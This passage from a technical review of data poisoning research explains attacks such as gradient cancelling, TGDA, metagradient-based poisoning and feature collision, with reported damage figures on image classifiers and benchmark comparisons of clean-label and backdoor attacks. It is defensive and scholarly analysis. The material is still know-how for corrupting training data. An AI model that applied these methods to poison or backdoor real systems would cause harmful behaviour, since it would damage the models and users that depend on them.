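- Some dataset makes training produce the target.
- The attacker finds the sample with the largest loss gap in every round. This is feasible for a linear support vector machine. For logistic regression the researchers relied on gradient-based search with random restarts, so the theorem does not strictly cover those experiments.

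In the version published in 2021, Suya and colleagues strengthen the third assumption to require that some dataset produce the target even when the victim's penalty is 1 + δ times as strong, for some positive δ. This closes a gap in the preprint, whose definition of γ allows it to be zero for some targets. Under the stronger assumption, the preprint's argument gives a γ of at least δ/(1 + δ), which can still be small. If δ is 0.1, the guarantee may require 11 times as much poison as it would with γ = 1.

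A is a sum over the clean samples, so twice as much clean data needs roughly twice as much poison for the same guarantee. The theorem therefore guarantees that the attacker eventually gets close to the target, but not within any particular poison budget. It doesn't apply to neural networks, because their training is not convex.

### How much poison a target needs

Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples, by comparing the target w with any rival model v. Training produces w only if w scores at least as well as v on the clean and poisoned data together. The clean data may favour v by some total amount, and each poisoned sample can favour w by only so much. The number of poisoned samples must therefore be at least

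(total advantage of v on the clean data) / (largest advantage of w on any one allowed sample).

Suppose a rival model v has an advantage of 500 over the target model w on the clean data, and no poisoned sample can give w an advantage of more than 2 over v. The attacker then needs at least 250 poisoned samples to produce w. Both advantages are differences in loss, including the penalty on large weights. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, so the researchers calculate one for each model that their attack passes through and keep the highest bound.

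When the loss difference between models has no limit, as can happen with unlimited features, the bound depends on the rival model v, though they remark that it is zero. Suppose the victim uses hinge loss without a penalty, and v is w multiplied by a number c just below 1. Then the loss of w on any sample is at most 1 − c lower than the loss of v. As c approaches 1, the bound per clean sample becomes ⟨w, g⟩, which is the reachability threshold τ for hinge loss.

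The table compares the bound with the number of samples the attack used against support vector machines. For Adult, a dataset of census records, the attacker wanted the model to classify three clusters of low-income people as high-income. For the other datasets, the attacker wanted a given overall test error.

| Dataset and goal | Clean samples | Poisoned samples used | Lower bound | Bound as share of samples used |
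|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first cluster | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 89% |
| Adult, second cluster | 15,682 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 87% |
| Adult, third cluster | 15,682 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 86% |
| Digits 1 and 7, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 50% |
| Digits 1 and 7, 10% error | 13,007 | 5,458 | 3,850 | 71% |
| Digits 1 and 7, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 79% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 | 47% |
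| Dogfish, 20% error | 1,800 | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 49% |

On Adult, no attack could have produced the same models with much less poison. On Dogfish, either the attack used up to twice as much as necessary or the bound is too low. The bounds apply to the exact models that the attack produced, which were close but not identical to the targets. A different model that makes the same mistakes may need fewer poisoning samples.

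With the same targets and amounts of poison, the KKT attack left the support vector machine with accuracies of 15.4%, 6.9% and 20.3% on the three Adult clusters, while the online attack left it with 0.5%, 0.0% and 0.3%. On the digits and Dogfish, the two attacks did about equally well against support vector machines.

### Matching only the direction

Gradient matching looks similar to gradient cancelling but has a different objective. Geiping and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for targeted attacks, and Lu and colleagues adapt it to indiscriminate ones. In the adapted version, the attacker first defines a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Lowering this loss on the clean data makes the model worse. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned samples so that the gradient of their ordinary loss points in the same direction as the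 gradient of the reversed loss. When the two gradients align, a training step on the poison also moves the model towards wrong answers on the clean data.

The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the gradients. The lengths matter if the attacker wants training to stop at particular parameters. If g = (3, 4) and ε = 3%, cancelling g requires an average poisoned gradient of about (−100, −133). A poison set with an average gradient of (−3, −4) points in the right direction but cancels only 3% of g. The direction may also be right only at the parameters where the attacker measured it, and training soon moves the model away from them.

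Gradient matching therefore does not lead to any particular set of parameters. When Lu and colleagues applied it to linear regression on two-dimensional random data, it produced a different line at every poisoning ratio, whereas gradient cancelling always produced the target line. This matters less in a targeted attack, where any parameters that misclassify the chosen image will do.

### The comparison on neural networks

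Lu and colleagues compared gradient cancelling with gradient matching and TGDA, an attack they published in 2022, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They chose the target parameters for gradient cancelling with a method that directly edits a clean model's parameters to do as much damage as possible within a set distance. After each attack, they retrained the victim model from scratch to convergence on the clean and poisoned data, using the same random seed each time.

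The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points. Each cell in the last three columns lists the results at ε = 3%, 10% and 100%.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Loss at the target itself | Gradient cancelling | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 / 63.83 / 67.01 | 2.79 / 4.01 / 8.97 | 3.33 / 8.14 / 12.13 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 / 20.10 / 23.80 | 1.11 / 1.31 / 4.76 | 2.01 / 3.80 / 6.94 |
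| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 / 16.40 / 18.33 | 5.54 / 6.28 / 17.21 | 6.01 / 7.62 / 9.80 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 / 16.11 / 20.15 | 4.42 / 6.52 / 14.33 | 5.53 / 7.72 / 10.85 |

Gradient cancelling reduced accuracy the most in every case. At ε = 3%, the convolutional network lost almost nine times as much accuracy to it as to TGDA, so TGDA's weak results were not due to a limit on what 3% poison can do in this setting. The advantage was smaller for ResNet-18 and almost disappeared at ε = 100%, where gradient cancelling reduced accuracy by 18.33 points and TGDA by 17.21. A fully connected network on MNIST lost 6.10, 9.77 and 12.05 points to gradient cancelling, compared with 1.50 points to TGDA at ε = 3% and 5.49 at 100%.

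Clipping the poisoned pixels to the range of the clean data weakened the attack on MNIST at ε = 3%, as it did at 100%. The accuracy loss fell from about 23 points to 11.3 for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the fully connected network, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. On the convolutional network, the clipped attack still reduced accuracy about five times as much as TGDA did. Lu and colleagues don't report clipped results for the two ResNets, so it is unclear how much of the 13.73-point loss on CIFAR-10 would remain if the poisoned images were clipped.

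### Much of the gain comes from the target

Gradient cancelling had both a new search method and a new source of targets, and the experiment that reused TGDA's models as targets helps to separate their effects. At ε = 3%, gradient cancelling with these targets lowered accuracy by 2.66 points for logistic regression, 1.39 for the fully connected network and 0.98 for the convolutional network. With the same amount of poison, TGDA had lowered it by 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11. Gradient cancelling therefore had no advantage over TGDA at this ratio when it used TGDA's targets, and its large lead in the table depended on the more damaging targets.

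Those targets weren't the best possible either. As the previous section described, halving the logistic regression target nearly doubled the damage at ε = 3%, with no change to the search.

The line through the origin shows how sensitive an attack can be to this choice. For each target slope below, the poisoned point is at the position that minimises r.

| Target slope | Position of the poisoned point | Remaining r | Slope after training | Clean loss |
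|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.21 | −2.41 | 0 | −0.21 | 1.46 |
| −0.3 | −1.67 | −0.47 | −0.18 | 1.38 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.75 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

An attacker who aims for a slope of −0.3 misses it but does more damage than one who aims for 0 and reaches it. Aiming for −1, which would be the most harmful slope in the table if reached, does the least damage. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, aiming for a very harmful but unreachable target also sometimes worked better than reaching a modest one.

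Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing the target. Suya and colleagues say their work offers no principled way to do it, and they use targets made with flipped labels. Lu and colleagues suggest editing the clean model by different amounts, discarding targets whose threshold τ exceeds the available ε, and running gradient cancelling on the rest. The attacker then keeps the targets for which gradient cancelling makes r small, and picks the one that reduces validation accuracy the most. This search over models takes less compute than differentiating through training, but it is not guaranteed to find the best target.

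### When training ends somewhere else

For a support vector machine with a strongly convex penalty, r = 0 guarantees that training ends at w. In a neural network, w may be a stationary point that training never reaches. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b has loss (ab − 1)² on the clean point (1, 1). An attacker might target a = b = 0, because the network then predicts 0 for every input. The gradient there is zero, so r = 0 before the attacker adds any poison. But gradient descent in small steps from almost any random start ends where ab = 1, and the network fits the clean point perfectly.

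A small but non-zero r can also mislead the attacker, because training may still end far from the target. Near a minimum, a leftover gradient of 0.001 shifts the parameters by about 0.001 in a direction where the curvature is 1, but by about 10 where it is 0.0001. The Hessian therefore still determines the distance from the target, even though the attacker avoided computing it during the search. A search that minimises the length of r gives both directions equal weight.

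The retraining results show that the attack can work on real networks despite these problems. When Lu and colleagues set ε equal to τ(2), the two-class threshold, the retrained networks lost almost as many points as their targets. The convolutional network lost 23.77 points, compared with 24.78 at its target, and ResNet-18 lost 19.98, compared with 21.69. These attacks used about as much poisoned data as clean data, or more.

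However, all of these victims started training from the same random seed. A shared seed makes attacks easier to compare, because none benefits from a luckier start, but it does not show how much the damage varies between seeds, and Lu and colleagues do not report this variation. It may also favour attacks that target chosen parameters. The targets are edited versions of clean models, and if those models were trained from the same seed, the victim started from a point that naturally leads close to the target. A real victim would choose its own seed, and its training could settle near a different minimum, where the poisoned gradients no longer cancel the clean ones.

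## Why were deep networks hard to poison, and what changed in 2025?

Most early attacks optimised their poisoned samples one at a time. At ε = 3%, an attacker would need 1,500 poisoned images for a training set of 50,000, and simulating training for each one would take a huge amount of computation. Lu and colleagues designed their 2022 attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), to make poisoning practical for neural networks.

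### The attacker moves first

TGDA simulates the leader-follower game between attacker and victim in short rounds. In each round, the attacker takes a few steps that raise the validation loss, then a simulated victim takes a few training steps on the clean data and the current poison. The attacker follows the total gradient, which includes the victim's response through the hypergradient −gᵀH⁻¹M.

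A generator network, like the one in the KFAC experiments, produces the poisoned samples and can create tens of thousands of them in one pass. Lu and colleagues report that TGDA ran at least ten times faster than earlier attacks.

Part of that speed comes from not fully training the simulated victim between the attacker's moves, although the formula assumes that it is fully trained. In the earlier example, a model estimates the average of 100 numbers, one of them poisoned, with a trained average of 5 and a validation point of 4. The true hypergradient is 0.01, so the attacker should raise the poisoned number. If the simulated model has only reached 3, then g = 3 − 4 = −1 and the formula gives −0.01, so the attacker lowers the number. Later rounds can correct this as the model trains further, but in a deep network the attacker doesn't know how far the simulated victim is from being fully trained.

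### A weak search or a real barrier?

TGDA still did little damage at ε = 3%, lowering ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 percentage points. Results like this led Lu and colleagues to ask in 2023 whether such attacks were weak because of poor optimisation or because of a real barrier.

The size of the parameter changes suggests a barrier to poisoning. TGDA changed the parameters of a logistic regression by 245% of their original size but lowered its accuracy by only 2.79 points, while random changes of 100% lowered it by 67.69 points. For the convolutional network, TGDA changed the parameters by 74% and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, while a random change of 100% lowered it by 79.87 points. Training on poisoned data therefore reduced accuracy far less than random parameter changes of comparable size.

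One would expect this when clean data have 97% of the weight in training, because the parameters probably still fit the clean data wherever they end up. A deep network may even have enough parameters to fit both the poisoned and the clean samples, whereas a linear model often has to fit one set less well to fit the other. If so, better optimisation would help the attacker only a little.

The success of gradient cancelling suggests the opposite, since it found much more damaging poison sets that TGDA had missed. But those sets contained pixel values outside the range of normal images, and the damage shrank when Lu and colleagues restricted pixels to that range. By 2023 it was still unclear whether valid images could seriously damage a modern network if they made up only a few per cent of its training data. Learning theory was of little help, because most of its results on poisoned training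 concern worst-case data rather than the data people use in practice.

An attacker can settle this question by finding such images, but failing to find them doesn't settle it.

### Replaying the training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) took two steps towards a stronger attack. They computed the exact hypergradient (which they call the metagradient) of a complete training run, and changed the training procedure to make this gradient useful.

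Software for automatic differentiation records every elementary operation in a calculation and then applies the chain rule backwards. Applied directly to training, it would have to store terabytes of intermediate results even for a small model trained on handwritten digits. Saving only the model's state after each training step takes less memory, but still too much for a large model. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few of these states and recomputes the others as needed.

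Suppose training takes 100 steps. The attacker trains once and saves every tenth state. They then go back to step 90, repeat the last ten steps while saving each state, and differentiate backwards through them. They delete those ten states, do the same from step 80, and so on back to the beginning. They never need to store more than about 20 states at once.

For longer runs, the attacker divides each segment into smaller ones in the same way. With T training steps and k segments at each level, REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, a model with 110 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps. It counts four bytes per parameter and leaves out anything else the optimiser stores.

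| Method | States stored | Memory | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 10,000 | 4,400 GB | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 100 | 200 | 88 GB | 3 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | 40 | 18 GB | 5 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 27 | 12 GB | 14 |

The attacker also has to run the backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues put the computation needed to differentiate through a gradient step at two to three times that of an ordinary backward pass, and they could not use some of the software that makes normal training fast. All this yields only one hypergradient, so with k = 10, a search of 100 steps would need the equivalent of 500 training runs, not counting the backward passes.

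Replaying works only if training is deterministic, so the attacker must fix the order of the data and every other random choice within a run. Replaying avoids the error from stopping early, which affected the truncated runs of 2017, and the error from running gradient descent in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to 2 billion parameters, though in tasks other than poisoning.

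### Exact gradients can still be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the hypergradients were infinite and most were useless for optimisation, so accuracy had not been the only obstacle.

Gradients can explode when the attacker computes them backward through a training run. Each backward step multiplies a vector by I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the curvature. In a direction of negative curvature, the factor is greater than 1, so the vector's component in that direction grows. If the factor is 1.1 at every step, the component becomes too large for 32-bit floating point after about 930 steps.

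Adam, a widely used optimiser, can also cause trouble because it divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so a parameter whose gradients have been tiny can produce an enormous hypergradient. In their language-model experiments, Engstrom and colleagues added a small constant inside the square root to limit the slope. With a constant of 10⁻⁷, the slope can't exceed about 1,600.

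A finite hypergradient may also be useless if the landscape is rough. Suppose the damage from a poisoned value x is x + 0.1 sin(1000x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the damage by about 1. But the exact slope is 1 + 100 cos(1000x), which swings between −99 and 101 and is negative for almost half of all values of x. An attacker who follows the slope uphill soon stops at the top of a nearby ripple.

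In optimisation theory, a function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Gradient ascent with a step size of 1/β always increases such a function unless the gradient is zero. In the example, β is 100,000, so steps with this guarantee are too short to cross a ripple.

### Measuring metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues wanted to know how smooth a training procedure was without having to rely on its hypergradients, which might themselves contain numerical errors. Let D(P) be the damage after training on the poison set P, v a direction in which to change the samples, and u a small distance. They define metasmoothness as

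|D(P + 2uv) − 2D(P + uv) + D(P)| / u².

This measures how much the slope changes between the first step of length u and the second, so a lower value means smoother training. Computing it takes three training runs.

The number is hard to interpret, and it depends on how the attacker measures damage as well as on training, so there is a second measure, empirical metasmoothness, based on the trained parameters themselves. The researcher trains three times: on the original data, on data changed by uv, and on data changed by 2uv. Each parameter scores 1 if it moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and −1 if it reverses. Empirical metasmoothness is the average of these scores, weighted by how much each parameter changes between the first and third runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and here, higher is better.

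For example, suppose one parameter rises by 2 and then by 1, and another rises by 3 and then falls by 2. The first scores 1 with a weight of 3, and the second scores −1 with a weight of 1, so the average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The second parameter moved more in total but has less influence. If it had fallen by 3, its weight would be zero and the average would be 1. This weighting makes rough training look smoother than it is, so the score is better suited to comparing training procedures than to judging one on its own.

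Engstrom and colleagues measured the score for many versions of ResNet-9, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. They perturbed the pixels of 1,000 random training images in one random direction. The score strongly predicted how far they could raise the validation loss by following hypergradients, even though a single direction reveals little about the rest of such a large space. They also plotted the loss on individual test images as they perturbed the training data in two directions. The surfaces were visibly smoother for training procedures with high scores.

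### Making training smoother

They then searched combinations of changes to the training procedure, drawn from a fixed list, for the one with the highest score. Standard procedures scored poorly. Wider layers helped and batch size had an effect, but two other changes were crucial.

The first change was to place batch normalisation before each activation function (the non-linear step in a layer) instead of after it, which made training smoother. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network so that they have a standard mean and spread within each batch of images. The second change was to scale down the network's final outputs, by a factor of about ten in the poisoning experiment.

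For that experiment they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a slight change to a pixel can switch which value the network uses, whereas an average changes gradually.

These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ones, though the most accurate were not always the smoothest. The smooth network in the poisoning experiment reached 92.4% accuracy on clean data, compared with 92.8% for a standard version.

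### A thousand altered images

For the poisoning test, Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the training images, so λ, the share altered, was 2.5% and ε was about 2.6%. (Engstrom and colleagues use ε for the share.) The attacker knew the rest of the training set and the training procedure, but not the test images.

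The search started with the 1,000 images unchanged. At every step, the attacker trained a model on the current data and computed the hypergradient of its loss on a batch of validation images. They then moved each value a fixed amount in the direction of its hypergradient's sign, so a few huge entries could not dominate the step. Finally, they put the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1.

The attacker also optimised the labels. Each label could be any set of probabilities, such as 60% cat and 40% ship, rather than a single class, so the attacker could use gradients to adjust it. The attack might be weaker against the many victims that would accept only one class per image. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the damage, because Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that attacks that only flip labels are weak and often fail against deep networks.

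The attack lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on this dataset when trained on clean data. The loss of about 14 points is more than five times the percentage of images altered. Engstrom and colleagues note that earlier attacks had struggled to reduce a deep network's accuracy by more than the share of data the attacker controlled.

At each step of the search, the researchers trained a new model from a new random starting point on freshly shuffled data. The search therefore had to find poisoned images that work across many training runs, not just from one lucky starting point.

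In practice, an attacker can't make the victim use a smooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested the finished poison on a standard ResNet-9 trained without their modifications. Its accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the drop under the smooth procedure. The attacker therefore needs smoothness far more in the simulation than in the victim's training. However, the two procedures were similar, so this was an easy test of whether the poison transfers.

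These results show that a 2.5% poison set of valid images can seriously damage a residual network, and that much of such networks' earlier protection came from the difficulty of finding such a set. They don't show how much of the improvement came from exact gradients, smoother training or the freedom to change labels.

### Two figures for gradient cancelling

Engstrom and colleagues also ran gradient cancelling, the strongest earlier attack, and found that it lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.73 points on the same dataset, though the experiments differed in several ways.

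| | Lu and colleagues | Engstrom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | ResNet-18 | ResNet-9 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.95% | 92.4% |
| Poison | 3 added per 100 clean images | 1,000 of 40,000 images altered |
| Pixel values | Apparently not limited | Between 0 and 1 |
| Victim's training | Until convergence | 12 or 18 passes through the data |
| Accuracy lost to gradient cancelling | 13.73 points | Under 1 point |

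(Engstrom and colleagues give 12 passes in their main text and 18 in their list of settings.)

In a footnote, Engstrom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their limit on pixel values, which probably explains much of it. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels of their poisoned digits, the accuracy loss at ε = 3% fell by 39% to 51%, depending on the model. But the same reduction on CIFAR-10 would still leave a loss of about 7 to 8 points, far more than 1. Clipping might weaken the attack more on photographs than on digits, but Lu and colleagues report no clipped results for CIFAR-10.

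The amount of poison can't account for much of the rest, since λ was 2.9% in one experiment and 2.5% in the other. It also doesn't seem to matter whether the attacker adds poisoned images or replaces clean ones with them. Lu and colleagues tried both on handwritten digits, and the convolutional network lost 9.55 points when they added poison and 9.62 when they replaced clean images.

Labels may explain why the new attack was stronger, but they don't explain the low figure for gradient cancelling. Lu and colleagues reported 13.73 points without changing the labels of their poisoned images.

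The victim's training is a more likely cause. Gradient cancelling makes the gradients sum to nearly zero at one chosen set of parameters, and a short training run may never reach those parameters. Engstrom and colleagues also flipped and shifted the images at random during training. Shifting an image changes its gradient, so poison that exactly cancels the clean gradient before the shift may not do so afterwards.

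The attack is also sensitive to its settings. In the earlier experiments with halved targets, changing the target parameters nearly doubled the damage. Engstrom and colleagues describe the general method but give no target or settings for their own run, so the low result could partly reflect a poor choice of target.

Both figures can therefore be correct for their own experiments. The claim that the new attack is ten times stronger holds for valid images and this victim network. With no limit on the pixels, the earlier gradient cancelling attack had lowered a residual network's accuracy by almost 14 points, so a drop of this size was not new. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same network, pixel limits and freedom over labels, and would tune the target parameters for that network.

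### Poison built from malicious gradients

Another group of attacks avoids computing the hypergradient. The attacker chooses a gradient that would harm the model, then looks for samples that produce it.

In federated learning, many participants compute updates on their own data and send them to a central server. A dishonest participant can send any gradient at all. An attacker who can only submit data is more restricted, because the gradient has to be computed from that data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some convex problems the restricted attacker can do just as much harm.

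Their theorem covers systems that learn a shared model together with a personal model for each user. It assumes that any user who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model close to the one they want. An attacker can then label a large amount of data with a model of their choice, and the system learns that model as the attacker's personal model, which influences the shared one. If a convergent sequence of malicious gradients can bring the shared model to a target, some dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that target. The theorem gives no upper limit on how large that dataset must be, and it requires convex losses, so it does not cover neural networks.

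Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested the idea on neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. Their attacker sees the victim's current parameters at every training step and knows how the victim will update them. The attacker doesn't see the victim's batch of clean images, but estimates the batch's gradient from similar images. At each step, the attacker chooses a malicious gradient, optimises a few images so that their gradients resemble it, and adds those images to the batch.

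An image that produces the gradient an attacker needs may not exist. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, while a network usually has far more parameters, so adjusting a single image cannot produce most gradients. To reverse a batch's average gradient with 1% poison, the poisoned gradients must also be more than 99 times as long as the clean ones.

The results depended heavily on the malicious gradient and the victim's optimiser. When the attacker could send gradients directly, 1% poison reduced a convolutional network to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, under either plain gradient descent or Adam. When the attacker had to send valid images instead, trying to reverse the gradient with 1% poison slowed training slightly at most. It worked better to shift every entry of the average clean gradient by a multiple of its usual variation, so that the result still looked fairly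 normal. With 1% poison and plain gradient descent, this strategy made three of four training runs diverge.

Against Adam, the same attack only delayed training. The network normally reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, in epoch 4 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With 1% poison, its best was 66.3% in epoch 6, and with 20% poison, it was 62.1% in epoch 22. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that Adam limits the damage because it normalises the gradients, which prevents training from diverging so abruptly. A small vision transformer was also vulnerable, but only at higher shares of poison.

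They also tested Multi-Krum, a defence that discards gradients far from the others. A version meant to withstand 10% malicious contributions let through more than 90% of the poisoned images built with the shifted gradient. When 5% of contributions were malicious, the attack drastically reduced accuracy despite the defence. Limiting the poisoned images to small changes to real ones made the attack weaker.

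A 1% share here involves more distinct poisoned images than in an ordinary poisoning attack, because the attacker makes new images for every batch while the victim reuses its clean images in each epoch. Over 50 epochs, the attacker would submit about half as many different poisoned images as there are clean ones. The attacker also needs constant access to the victim's parameters. This attacker can correct every mistake at the next step, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had to choose 1,000 images before training started.

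*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack that does not need constant access. It targets networks that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input. If a unit's input is negative for all training samples, the unit outputs only zeros and passes no gradient back, so it may never recover.

The attacker knows the victim's architecture, loss function and training data, but not its random starting parameters. The attacker first puts its own model into a bad state, using one of two methods. One trains the model on a short sequence of clean images, chosen one by one to make the weights in one layer as low as possible. The other rearranges the weights in neighbouring layers to concentrate negative contributions in a few places. The attacker then computes the gradient that images of one digit produce in this damaged model, and optimises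 new images to produce a gradient in the same direction. The victim adds these images to its training set, shuffles the set and trains from its own random starting parameters.

In most tests, a fully connected network trained for five epochs on 60,000 clean images of handwritten digits and 200 poisoned ones (ε = 0.33%) reached about 86% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 96% after clean training. That is a large drop for so little poison, especially since the attacker never simulates the victim's full training.

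These results call for caution because Li and colleagues ran each test only once. They also compared the poison with clean training, so it is unclear whether 200 less carefully made images would have done the same. A loss of 8 to 10 points is roughly what would result if the network stopped recognising a single digit, so the poison may not have damaged its ability to learn in general.

Some of the networks recovered within the five epochs. With the second method, the network attacked with images labelled 6 stayed at 86% to 87% for four epochs and then rose to about 94% or 95% in the fifth. When the attacker used 2,000 images covering all ten digits, the network returned to nearly clean accuracy under both methods, even though it received ten times as much poison.

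## Why can an optimised poison set fail when the victim retrains?

An attacker has to finish the poison set before the victim trains, so can only test it on simulated training runs. The victim's run will start from different random parameters and go through the data in a different order. The victim may also flip, shift or crop the images at random, a standard practice called data augmentation, and may use a different architecture, optimiser or number of epochs.

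Let r stand for all these choices, and ŵ(P, r) for the parameters that training then produces. An attacker who wants the false label y for one input x should solve this problem:

minimise the average, over r, of the loss of ŵ(P, r) on (x, y), over P.

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) describe the attacker's goal as an average over all the starting parameters and training paths that the victim might plausibly use. The usual bilevel problem has a single ŵ, which amounts to fixing r in advance. They found that poison optimised against a single network overfits to that network, much as a model can memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones.

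### A perfect attack on the wrong run

Suppose the damage in one training run is p · (s + u), where the vector p describes the attacker's changes to the data and has length at most 1. The vector s has length 1 and is the same in every run. The vector u has length 3, differs from run to run, and is always at right angles to s and to the u of every other run.

An attacker who simulates one run maximises the simulated damage by pointing p along s + u, which gives √10, or about 3.16. The victim's run has a different u, so only s contributes and the damage falls to about 0.32. Pointing p along s alone would have given a damage of 1 in every run.

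The objective is linear, so it has no poor local optima, and the attacker found the best possible p for the simulated run. More steps, more restarts or a more accurate hypergradient would not help. Averaging over several simulated runs does help, because the different u vectors partly cancel.

| Simulated runs | Average simulated damage | Damage in a new run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 0.69 |
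| 24 | 1.17 | 0.85 |

Across these three attacks, real damage rises as simulated damage falls, so an attacker who chose by simulated damage would pick the attack that does the least real damage.

### Collisions that retraining undoes

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several remedies for this problem in targeted attacks that leave the labels alone. The early attacks avoided it by assuming that the victim reuses a network the attacker already has. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced one called feature collision. To make a classifier label a particular fish as a dog, the attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the fish. If f(x) is the list of values in that layer, t the fish and b the original dog, the attacker solves

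minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖² over x.

The second term keeps the image looking like a dog, so an honest labeller will label it as one. When the victim learns to put this image on the dog side of the boundary, the fish usually ends up there too.

In the first experiment, the victim froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Adding one poisoned photograph (λ = 0.06%) was enough to attack each of the 1,099 targets the researchers tried. The success rate stayed at 100% when no colour value could change by more than 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The last layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. The layers that created the collision were also identical in the simulation and the victim's model.

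The attack failed when the victim retrained every layer, even though training started from the pretrained parameters that the attacker had used. This time the attacker altered an image of a frog to match one of a plane. The original network represented the two images almost identically, so the search had succeeded. Retraining then adjusted the early layers until the network grouped the altered frog with other frogs again, while still grouping the plane with other planes.

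Shafahi and colleagues got around this with 50 poisoned images made from different photographs (λ = 0.1%), each overlaid with a copy of the target at 30% opacity. This made the network label birds as dogs about 60% of the time. But the overlay changes an image far more than the earlier limit of 2 allowed, and the victim still started from pretrained parameters. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from a random start, it failed at every budget they tested.

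*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduces the convex polytope attack, which is designed to work on networks the attacker has never seen. The attack surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, so no single image has to match the target.

### How far the published success rates fell

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-created the original tests of four attacks, using random targets and 100 trials each, and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Two were backdoor attacks with optimised images. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is for victims trained from scratch under the standard conditions of their new benchmark.

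| Attack | Original set-up | ResNet-18 victim | Architecture unknown to the attacker | Benchmark, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 88 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 80 | 86 (same as original) | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 18 | 2 | 2.7 |

Some of these drops occur even when the attacker guesses the victim's architecture correctly. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time on the small network of the original tests. On a ResNet-18 victim, it succeeded 18% of the time when the attacker apparently optimised against a ResNet-18 too, and 2% of the time when the attacker optimised against the small network. So most of the drop from 69% to 2% came from a victim that was harder to poison, and the wrong architecture accounted for the last 16 points. Feature collision reached only 4% on ResNet-18,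 whichever of the two networks the attacker optimised against.

The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 88% to 16% when the victim used MobileNetV2 instead of ResNet-18. The drop looks like a failure to transfer, but Schwarzschild and colleagues don't report how well the attack works when the attacker optimises against MobileNetV2 directly.

Ordinary training practices also weakened the attacks. With augmentation, normalised data and stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches), the success rate of the clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 1%, and that of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%. The target image can also differ from the one the attacker planned for. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target photograph was mirrored, which is a milder change than photographing the same object again.

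The benchmark fixes these conditions to compare attacks fairly. Every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and may change each colour value by at most 8. A victim that trains from scratch on CIFAR-10 has 500 poisoned images among 50,000 (λ = 1%) and uses augmentation. Three of the four attacks were designed for fine-tuning, so their from-scratch results are weak evidence of how well they work as intended. The benchmark also tests fine-tuning, using a victim network pretrained on a different dataset. In that test, none of the four succeeded more than a third of the time against the attacker's own network, or more than 10% of the time against other networks.

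### Averaging over models at different stages

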